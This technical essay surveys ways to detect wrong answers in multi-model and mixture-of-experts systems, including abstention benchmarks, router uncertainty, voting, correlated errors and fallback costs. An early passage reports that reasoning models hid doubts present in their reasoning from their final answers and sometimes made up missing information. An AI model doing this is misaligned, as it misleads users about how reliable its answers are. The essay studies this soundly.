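AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. An unanswerable question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or out-of-date facts, or leave out something essential. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, when the dog's weight isn't given. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model counted as abstaining if its answer expressed doubt or pointed out what was missing.

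Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models in the Llama family did no better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. In some cases the model made up the missing information.

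A prompt that described when to abstain improved the results. The grader, a small language model, matched human judgements on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may be noise. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

Researchers have since tried to train models to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning improves abstention, which would suggest that the damage to abstention comes from how developers train reasoning models and is avoidable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to write exactly "I don't know", so that a program can recognise an abstention without a language-model grader. Its test uses 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. Recall means little by itself, because a model that always refused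 would have perfect recall on that test even though only 44.7% of its refusals would be correct.

AbstentionBench is an imperfect guide to specialist models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as the dog question, from questions that a particular model can't answer. The pharmacist's question is of the second kind, because it has a definite answer that the medical model doesn't know.

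The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests the second group. Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis wrote 6,000 factual questions with the help of an automated question generator, covering 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without tools and are instructed to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right.

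Later figures come from the company's leaderboards: Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* for GPT-5.5, a September 2026 update by Artificial Analysis for Claude Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for a revised question set launched in October 2026. Some of the shares below are calculated from rounded scores, so they are approximate:

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
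|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The first three rows show wrong answers falling by half in less than a year, mostly because the models answered more questions correctly. When they couldn't answer correctly, they still usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This is avoidable. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1 but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

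However, a low hallucination rate doesn't make a model a good expert, since a model can achieve one by almost never answering. On the original questions, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Warning signs from one router and one expert

Comparing several models' answers is one way to look for errors, but it requires extra runs. Some signs of error can be found using only the router and the chosen expert.

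The simplest is the router's margin, the gap between its two highest weights. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the router spreads its weights:

$$H = -\sum_k \pi_k \log_2 \pi_k$$

For the pharmacist's question, the margin is 0.02 and the entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. If the router spread its weights evenly over 14 specialists, the margin would be zero and the entropy 3.8 bits. A small margin suggests a near tie between two experts when entropy is low, and no standout expert when entropy is high. Neither measure shows whether the leading expert can answer. ADAPT's score gap would also let the pharmacist's question through, because medicine would score far above the median specialist.

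Distance from the training data is another possible signal of risk. A system can compare a query's embedding with those of past queries and treat a distant one as risky. This should catch questions on unfamiliar topics, but a dosing question with a few legal words may sit close to hundreds of ordinary dosing questions. It differs from them only in needing the missing rule, and that may barely change the embedding of the whole question.

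The expert's token probabilities are most useful when the answer is short, as in a multiple-choice test, where one token is the whole answer. For longer answers, the system has to identify which tokens matter.

Another option is to ask the expert how sure it is. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies where this stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of question. They also cite one where further training improved it, and another where larger models gave better estimates when prompted in the right way. A specialist's stated confidence therefore needs checking on questions outside its field before anyone relies on it.

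A reasoning model's written reasoning offers another clue. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the grader read it, they found more expressions of doubt but also more false alarms, especially from a model trained to keep questioning its own work.

Even an accurate estimate of doubt leaves open what to do about it. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, split a model's expected loss into a reducible part, which a stronger model could remove, and an irreducible part, which no model could. Answering costs the sum of the two. Passing the question on costs the irreducible part plus a fee, and abstaining costs a fixed penalty. With an invented fee of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.40:

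| Question | Irreducible | Reducible | Cost of answering | Cost of passing on | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's question | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | **0.15** | 0.40 |
| Dog question without a weight | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | **0.40** |

A router that used only total uncertainty would treat the two questions alike. It would either waste a stronger model on the dog question or abstain from the pharmacist's question when help was available.

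The method requires classification tasks with several independent labels for each example, so that it can separate uncertainty caused by disagreement among people from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's training. It also assumes that the stronger model is better everywhere. A medical model and a legal model don't fit that assumption, because each is better in its own field. Peale and colleagues found little benefit over simpler methods in some of their tests, and expect the most benefit when the two kinds of uncertainty aren't correlated.

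### Routers that estimate their own uncertainty

A standard MoE router calculates one score per expert and treats that score as exact. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) replaces each token's scores with a probability distribution. A small added network predicts how uncertain each score is and which scores tend to vary together. The router draws 35 sets of scores from this distribution, converts each set to weights, averages the weights and runs the top experts as usual. The method added about 1% to the computation.

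They tested the method on three MoE models with multiple-choice questions in elementary science. The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table also includes a simpler method, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the router's input and averages the results:

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Bayesian | Error, standard | Error, dropout | Error, Bayesian |
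|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite (3B) | 74.6% | 74.0% | 25.2 points | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen (2.7B) | 80.4% | 80.2% | 12.7 points | 6.4 points | 1.4 points |
| DeepSeek (16B) | 80.2% | 80.0% | 16.8 points | 10.3 points | 5.4 points |

The standard Granite model got a quarter of the questions wrong, but its average confidence was about 99.8% if all of its calibration error was overconfidence. The Bayesian router removed nearly all of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout achieved most of the same gain on Granite. But Li and Wicker trained and tested the models on the same kind of question, so these results don't show that the confidence stays accurate in another field.

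In a further test that comes closer to that problem, the researchers trained Granite on only the elementary science questions, then checked whether its uncertainty was higher on questions from elsewhere. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random outside question gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Easy school science | Harder school science | Medicine | Law |
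|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, standard router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Entropy, Bayesian router | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.677 |
| Score variance, Bayesian router | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |

Router entropy is a weak signal in both versions. The variance of the scores works much better for medicine and law, probably because it keeps information that softmax discards, but it is no better than entropy for easy school science. A boundary query resembles familiar questions from at least one domain, so the school science results may better indicate how well score variance would detect it.

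The system may not need a signal from the router. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), an earlier thesis on the same approach, also measured the entropy of the model's final prediction. For medical questions, this scored 0.762 with the standard router, well above the 0.679 for router entropy. With the Bayesian router it scored 0.853, slightly better than the score variance. The Bayesian router may therefore help mainly by making the final prediction better reflect the model's uncertainty.

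*Variational Routing* reports an entropy score of 0.834 for medicine for a variant that adjusts how randomly the router picks experts, but the thesis reports 0.683. Most of the other figures for this test match, so it is unclear which score is right.

All of these scores measure whether the model detects a change of subject. A medical question counts as one Granite should flag even if it answers correctly, and an elementary question counts as one it should not flag even if it answers incorrectly. A system that used this signal to decide when to abstain would withhold some correct answers and give some confident wrong ones.

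### Risk-coverage curves

To judge whether a confidence signal is useful, researchers check how much accuracy improves as the system answers fewer questions. They rank the answers by confidence and set a threshold. Coverage (unrelated to coverage gaps) is the share of questions above the threshold, and risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. Peale and colleagues trace the idea of a classifier that may abstain to work by Chow in 1957, and these curves to work by El-Yaniv and others from 2010 onwards.

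With a good confidence signal, risk falls steadily as coverage shrinks, because the system drops its wrong answers first. Confident mistakes on boundary questions would stop that fall. Suppose a system receives 90 ordinary questions and 10 boundary questions. It gets 12 of the ordinary questions wrong, mostly with low confidence. It gets 8 of the boundary questions wrong, though it is at least 90% confident in all 10 answers.

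| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Risk on ordinary questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 13 | 15.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 9 | 15.0% | 2.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 turns away 25 questions but barely reduces the risk. On ordinary questions alone, the same change cuts risk by more than two thirds. An operator who tested only ordinary questions would expect a 2% error rate at the higher threshold but get 15%. Operators can address this in testing by collecting boundary questions and drawing a separate curve for them.

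The AA-Omniscience results can be read in the same way if partly right answers count as unanswered. On the revised questions, Claude Fable 5.1 has a coverage of about 90% and a risk of about 24%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has a coverage of about 63% and a risk of about 7%. Each pair of figures is only one point on a model's risk-coverage curve. If Claude Fable 5.1 dropped its least certain answers until it also covered 63%, its risk might fall to about 7% or stay well above that. The published scores don't show whether a model is unaware of its mistakes or just more willing to guess.

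### What a direct test would need

AbstentionBench mostly uses questions that nobody could answer as asked, AA-Omniscience sorts its questions into single domains, and Li and Wicker replace one subject with another. None of these tests was designed around questions that need knowledge from two fields. The claim that boundary queries are especially likely to get confident wrong answers therefore rests largely on inference. Mathematically, hard selection can hide a near tie, and there is good evidence that models often answer when they lack a fact, but how often both happen together in a real system is unknown.

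A direct test could use questions in sets of three. One would ask only for the daily dose, another only for the legal limit on an emergency supply, and the third would combine them by asking for the number of tablets. Researchers would run the medical and legal models on all three and record the router's weights, each model's confidence and whether each answer was right. If the medical model was as confident on the combined question as on the dose but much less accurate, that would support the claim. The test should also include a strong general model, since one that can give both the dose and the legal limit could answer the combined question correctly without any routing.

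## Disagreement between experts as a warning sign

If the router sends the pharmacist's question only to the medical model, the pharmacist sees one confident answer, 42 tablets. If the system also runs the legal model, which answers 15, it has two answers that can't both be right. Comparing them requires neither an answer key nor a model's estimate of its own confidence.

Some systems treat agreement as a sign of correctness. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a system that uses three models of different designs. If at least two give the same answer, the system returns it. If all three differ, it averages their probabilities and returns the answer with the highest average.

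### The argument from independent errors

The reasoning behind such systems has five steps:

1. Several experts answer the same question without seeing each other's answers.
2. Each expert is right fairly often.
3. Their errors are independent, so one expert's failure doesn't make another's more likely.
4. When two experts do fail together, their wrong answers usually differ.
5. Matching answers are therefore probably right, while differing answers suggest trouble.

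If a question has only one right answer, two different answers mean that at least one expert is wrong. Trusting an answer the experts agree on is riskier, because it depends on all the earlier steps.

Suppose two models each answer a share $a$ of questions correctly. Let $f$ be the share on which both fail, and $m$ the share of those joint failures in which they give the same wrong answer. Both models are then right on a share $2a - 1 + f$ of questions, and

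$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{2a - 1 + f}{(2a - 1 + f) + f m}$$

Take two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions. With independent errors, both fail on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of questions. If the three wrong options are equally tempting, the models match on a third of those. Now suppose instead that both fail on 12% of questions and match 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions:

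| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| One right, one wrong | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 48 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 72 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98% | 91% |

The share of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer rises from 1.3% to 7.2%, although neither model has become less accurate. The models also agree more often, on 79% of questions instead of 65%, so an operator who tracked only the agreement rate might think the system had improved.

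Disagreement is still a useful warning when the models' errors are correlated, but it misses more of them. If the system returns the first model's answer, 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. Disagreement flags 187 of these wrong answers when errors are independent and 128 when they are correlated.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the models are inaccurate. If each model were right only 30% of the time, an agreed answer would be right 36% of the time, even with independent errors. Models that talk to each other also no longer give separate opinions. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of small models can come to agree confidently on false claims through discussion. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

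### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that get the same question wrong choose different wrong answers. They used two public leaderboards that store each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

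| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Match expected by chance | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

The chance figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models matched more often than chance. Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were of similar size. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Two models with no publicly known link, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

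Models that make the same mistakes may not have learned them from the same data. Many questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest, and two models could choose it independently. A faulty answer key also creates shared "errors" when models agree on the right answer. Accurate models make fewer real mistakes, so faulty keys probably account for a larger share of their recorded errors, which could partly explain why those errors match more often.

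Models can also agree because they favor the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time. With the options in their original order, the smallest Llama model chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Two models with that habit would often agree when neither knew the answer. Ali recommends rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every position.

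An operator who treats agreement as evidence that an answer is right has to allow for shared wrong answers, whatever their cause. The cause affects the remedy, since buying a model from another company may reduce errors that come from shared training data but won't prevent those that arise because a wrong option is tempting.

### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

Majority voting extends the argument from two experts to many. Its classical basis is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) summarises: a majority vote becomes more accurate as independent voters join, provided each does better than chance. Correlation weakens the effect. If every pair of $N$ voters has correlation $\rho$ between being right or wrong, the vote count varies as much as it would with this number of independent voters:

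$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies this formula to language models. In the correlated example above, $\rho$ is 0.5, so 15 models would count as 1.9 independent voters, and adding more would never raise that number above two.

In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published a test that shows how far a real vote can fall short. Law students and a project team wrote the questions, legal experts reviewed them, and 15 models answered without internet access. On the 305 four-option questions:

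| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If each of the 15 models had an independent 74.6% chance of getting each question right, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. But the real models often failed together, and when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

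That 87% may not be comparable with the 60% from HELM. Suppose five models answer a question wrongly, four choosing B and one choosing C. Then 80% of them chose the most popular wrong option, but only 6 of the 10 pairs match, or 60%. If Manrique and colleagues measured the share that chose the most popular wrong option, their figure would be higher than a pairwise figure for the same answers.

They say the vote failed to beat the best model because the models' errors were correlated. The models' unequal ability probably also contributed. Ten of the 15 models, some of them from 2024, scored below 80%, yet each one's vote counted as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *RAL2M* (2026) describes how the two problems combine when several weaker but highly correlated models outvote a strong one. Voting still beat the average model by almost ten points, so it would help an operator who did not know which model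 was best.

Manrique and colleagues also conclude that no rule for combining the answers could recover the missing 14 points without an answer key, but they tested only one equal-weight vote, which can't establish that. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that any answer an expert proposes can win a weighted vote if that expert has enough weight. The hard part is finding the right weights for each question. No weights would have helped on the five questions that all 15 models missed, though, because a vote can't return an answer that nobody proposed.

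Those five questions don't clearly show that the models lacked legal knowledge. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one depended on a document the models didn't receive, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine.

### One model agreeing with itself

Running many different models is expensive, so developers often ask one model the same question several times. In self-consistency, the system returns the most common answer, and some systems also use the share of samples that gave it as a confidence score. Voting in this way usually improves accuracy when a model makes occasional mistakes. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the system more likely to return it. *Multi-agent Scaling* reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model, so even unlimited samples would count as fewer than two independent votes.

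Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this score in July 2026. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students ran three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on science questions from GPQA Diamond and mathematics problems from AIME. They collected 50 answers per question in each run, 265,000 in all. These are some of the results on GPQA, where "high agreement" means that at least 80% of the answers matched:

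| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with high agreement | Wrong despite high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often but were no more accurate than the mini version's. They were wrong 48% of the time when agreement was high and, on these figures, about 65% when it was lower. The mini version with step-by-step reasoning was wrong 28% of the time when agreement was high and about 62% when it was lower. Agreement therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better for the smaller model.

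The audit has several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates of the runs. Ding reran part of the comparison with known versions on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 again showed higher agreement than the mini version at the same accuracy. All three models date from 2025 and lack the built-in reasoning of newer ones, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

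A smaller check used newer models from another company, with ten answers per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. The larger model's answers again agreed more often without being more accurate, though 48 questions are too few for a precise comparison.

That check also compared models from different companies. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong, as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Ding would have expected matches on 27% to 38% of these questions, after allowing for each model's tendency to favor certain answer letters. The difference for Opus could be due to chance. On at least one of these questions, all four models chose the same option and the answer key listed another, so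 the key may be wrong.

### What other models add

Different models share many mistakes, but not all of them. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models can catch errors that one model keeps repeating. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies and ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation.

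For each question, the researchers compared the meanings of the answers rather than the exact words. The self-consistency score used ten answers from one model, and the cross-model score also used ten, two from each of the five models. They compared the scores using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one.

The cross-model score did better on average on every task. Its largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. It helped most on questions where one model gave nearly the same answer every time, which is where self-consistency fails. On those questions, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

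The practical gains were smaller. When the system answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the least uncertainty, accuracy rose from 66.2% with self-consistency to 69.2% with the cross-model score. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. This may be because models that have learned the same misconception agree on it, although Hamidieh and colleagues point instead to the many valid ways to word an answer on that test.

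Ali found a similar benefit in one case, where two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own answers did. Ali noticed this after the main analysis, so the result needs testing on other models.

### When the second opinion comes from a non-specialist

All these tests compared general models. In a pool of specialists, however, most members are weak on any given question by design. If a legal model disagrees with a medical model about a diagnosis, the disagreement may only reflect the legal model's weakness in medicine.

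The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a medical specialist is right on 90% of four-option medical questions and the system compares its answers with a second model's. Errors are independent and wrong answers spread evenly:

| Second model's accuracy | The two disagree | Specialist right when they agree | Specialist right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 99.6% | 48% |
| 60% | 45% | 98% | 81% |
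| 40% | 62% | 95% | 87% |
| 25% (guessing) | 75% | 90% | 90% |

When a specialist disagrees with an equally accurate model, the specialist is wrong about half the time, so the disagreement is a strong warning. Disagreement with a model that is right 40% of the time flags 62% of questions but raises the chance that the specialist is wrong only from 10% to 13%, and disagreement with a model that guesses at random doesn't raise it.

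Hamidieh and colleagues found some evidence of this across ten tasks. They measured how much an oracle router would gain over the best single model, a gain that is largest when models succeed on different questions. The larger the gain, the worse disagreement between models predicted errors (a correlation of −0.72). They explain that when each model is good at different questions, the others return wrong answers even on questions that one model gets right. With so few tasks, other differences between the tasks could also be responsible. For example, the task with the largest gain was summarisation, where two good summaries can differ.

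Disagreement also doesn't show which expert is wrong. When two models disagree, the vote is tied, and the wrong one may be more confident, as the medical model was when it answered 42 tablets with 90% confidence. Telling a model that an expert disagrees can make it less accurate. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), such a message lowered the accuracy of five models from 87% to 79% on medical questions and from 86% to 77% on legal ones. Four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, lost three percentage points in medicine and five in law.

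One solution is to give each expert's answer more weight in its own field. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (2026) does this with weights that depend on the question's context. But the system must then work out which field a question belongs to, which is the same task the router performs. That classification will be least certain for boundary queries, where a second opinion is most needed. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* instead estimates each expert's reliability from the answers alone, without an answer key. This method could overrate experts that make the same mistakes, because their answers agree.

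### Agreement in a coverage gap

In a coverage gap, no expert has the right answer, so any answer the experts agree on is wrong. Disagreement can therefore warn of a gap only if the experts make different mistakes. If neither the medical nor the legal model had learned the five-day limit, both might answer 42 tablets, and the system would have no warning. If they used different supply periods instead, their disagreement would expose the problem.

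Testing the models in pairs doesn't show how often the whole pool fails. Imagine three models and four equally common kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Pool 1: models that fail | Pool 2: models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both pools, each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter. But the first pool always has a competent expert, while the second has none for a quarter of the questions. Pairwise failure rates therefore don't determine how often the whole pool fails, and Josef Chen makes this point about real pools. On the MATH-500 problems, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted only about 40% as many whole-pool failures as occurred. To measure a coverage gap, an operator has to count the questions that every model fails.

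### Why different vectors are not different answers

An MoE model already runs several experts on every token, but a difference between their outputs does not necessarily indicate a problem. The experts in a layer return vectors, which the layer adds together, and two experts can return very different vectors while contributing to the same answer.

In the toy layer from the opening section, expert 1 returned (0.4, −1.0) and expert 3 returned (2.0, 1.0). These vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.08. Suppose, as a simplification, that the first number in each vector is the score for the word "tablets" and the second is the score for "days". Each expert then gives the higher score to "tablets", by 0.4 to −1.0 for expert 1 and 2.0 to 1.0 for expert 3, even though their vectors differ greatly.

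*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes estimating an expert's effect on the next word by projecting its vector onto the model's vocabulary. The estimate is approximate because the vector is added to others, and a later step rescales the total by an amount that depends on all of them. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) breaks a layer's output into features, which are patterns that people can often interpret. The strength of an active feature is a constant plus contributions from several experts. An expert that contributes nothing to a feature may be supplying another part of the output, so the lack of a contribution doesn't count as disagreement.

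Signals from inside the layer may still predict errors. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) detects false statements using routing signals, which it treats as a proxy for disagreement within the model. Part of its justification comes from image recognition, where disagreement between experts tracked uncertainty. But experts in that field can be complete networks. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, each expert labels the whole image, so the experts' outputs are competing answers. Routing signals in a language model need to be tested separately to see whether they predict wrong answers. If they do, they are useful whether or not they measure disagreement.

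Researchers could get competing answers from an MoE model by running the rest of the network under several routes and comparing the predicted words, as Yoon and colleagues did with 33 routes. The predictions would all depend on the same attention steps, the same other layers and mostly the same training, so their errors would probably be highly correlated.

### Choosing experts that fail differently

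A more varied pool of models might reduce shared errors, but studies differ on whether mixing models improves answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) found that a final model wrote better answers when it drew on drafts from several different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that repeated drafts from one strong model often worked better than drafts from a mixed team, especially when the team's models varied in quality.

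A simple identity explains how variety can mislead. For any two models,

$$\text{average error rate} = \text{both wrong} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{exactly one wrong})$$

In the correlated example, the error rate equals the joint failure rate plus half the split rate ($20\% = 12\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 16\%$). If accuracy stays fixed, more splits between the models therefore mean fewer joint failures, which makes voting more reliable. But adding a weak model also produces more splits, because it is wrong more often, so a developer who chose the pool with the most disagreement could end up with the worst models.

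In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) found that among the 4,060 possible teams of three drawn from 30 models, those with more disagreement gained less from voting, largely because they contained weaker models. After adjusting for accuracy, only one of five diversity measures still had a consistent relationship with the gain from voting in nearly all the checks. By that measure, teams whose members failed together more often gained less. The link was modest, and weaker on hard questions.

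In every team, another member could correct the best one on some questions. Yet a three-model vote beat its best member in only 10% of teams. That comparison favours the best member, because Donghwan Kim picked it using the same questions he scored it on. When he picked it on half the questions and scored it on the other half, the vote won in 19% of teams.

The gap in ability between models also affects how much weight each should get. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) reports that equal pooling works when models are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. When two models differed widely in accuracy on a digital forensics task, combining them helped only if one of them had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight.

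Choosing models that make different errors can still help once the candidates are good enough. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that teams of the most accurate models were often redundant, and that also favouring models with different errors improved results for all four ways of combining answers. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system for finding harmful posts in German. On one task, a specialist and the general classifiers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The developers treat such low agreement as a sign, but not proof, that a team is well chosen.

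For a pool of specialists, these findings suggest that a second medical model from another company would be a better check on medical answers than the legal model. Adding a second model in every field would double the number of specialists. A strong general model could instead check all of them, provided it is nearly as accurate as each specialist in that specialist's field.

### When a second answer is worth its cost

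In the correlated example, checking 1,000 answers takes 1,000 extra runs and catches 128 of the 200 errors, or about one error for every eight runs. It also flags 80 right answers. With the 90% accurate medical specialist and a second model that is right 40% of the time, 1,000 extra runs catch 80 errors and flag 540 right answers. If a person has to review every flag, reviewing the false alarms may cost more than the extra computation.

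Some forms of the check need less computation. In Gorbett's (2026) *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a second model processes the first model's answer instead of generating its own. The check measures how improbable the answer's words are under the second model, which takes one pass through that model. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling repeated answers from one model once they settle. The rule used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy, though about 60% of the majority answers were wrong with or without it.

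Another way to save money is to consult a second model only when the first model's confidence seems low. That would miss confident errors, where Hamidieh and colleagues found other models most useful. An operator could instead decide based on the harm an error could cause, checking every drug dose but not every recipe request.

A second answer is most useful to the operator when right answers match and wrong ones vary. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models seldom reach the same wrong one by chance. In Ding's audit, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness for GPT-4.1 mini was 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME, compared with 0.26 to 0.38 on four-option science questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models helped to choose among 12 answers that one strong model had written for each AIME problem. Their consensus picked a right answer whenever the 12 included one,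 which was on 56.7% of the problems. Self-consistency picked a right answer on 36.7%, a difference of six problems if the test used the usual 30.

The extra runs are also worthwhile only if they work better than simply using a better model. Ding tested a cascade that started with a cheaper GPT-4.1 model and escalated when its answers disagreed. The cascade's best accuracy was 36%, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini. It did worse because it sent difficult questions to the full GPT-4.1, which was less accurate on this set.

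## Fallback, abstention and other remedies

When a signal suggests that an answer may be wrong, the system can switch to another model, combine several answers, decline to answer or bring in a person. The right choice depends on whether the router failed to select a competent expert or the pool had none.

| Remedy | Can it fix misrouting? | Can it fix a coverage gap? | Failure it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
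| Switch to a general model | Yes, if that model is competent | No | The general model makes the same mistake |
| Run several models and combine their answers | Yes, if the right answer wins | No | A wrong majority |
| Abstain | It avoids the error but withholds an available answer | It avoids the error | The question stays unanswered |
| Let a sub-agent decline and give a reason | Yes, if the coordinator then reroutes | No, but the user learns what is missing | Sub-agents that don't recognise their limits |
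| Always use the best single model | Only where that model is competent | No | Questions that only other models can answer |
| Add a specialist | No | Yes, if the router picks it | A router that ignores the newcomer |
| Send the case to a person | Yes, if the person is competent | Yes, if the person is competent | Delays, and errors that no signal flags |

A general fallback model is part of the pool, so in a coverage gap it fails along with the specialists. A person is usually outside the pool and can fill the gap.

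Fallback and abstention apply to whole models and agents. A layer inside an MoE model can't decline an input, so researchers address its routing failures through training. Retraining only the router or making the experts more tolerant of bad routes has brought small gains.

### The cost of answering, switching and abstaining

Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_w$, abstaining costs $C_a$ and switching to a general model costs $c$. If the specialist is right with probability $p_s$ and the general model with probability $p_g$, the expected losses are

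$$L_{\text{answer}} = C_w(1 - p_s), \qquad L_{\text{switch}} = C_w(1 - p_g) + c, \qquad L_{\text{abstain}} = C_a$$

The system should take the option with the lowest expected loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and abstaining has a loss of 1, abstaining is better than answering when the chance of error exceeds 10%.

Now suppose the specialist is 70% likely to be right, the general model is 75% likely, and switching adds a loss of 0.3. Keeping the specialist has an expected loss of $10 \times 0.30 = 3.0$, while switching has a slightly lower expected loss of $10 \times 0.25 + 0.3 = 2.8$. Abstaining is better than either, with a loss of only 1. Switching is the best choice only if the system has to answer or if the loss from abstaining is more than 2.8. If that loss stays at 1, the general model would have to be more than 93% likely to be right for switching to be better than abstaining.

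The operator has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and this varies with the situation. An unanswered question does little harm if a customer can easily phone a help desk, but if a nurse needs to know a dose within minutes, no answer may be almost as bad as a wrong one.

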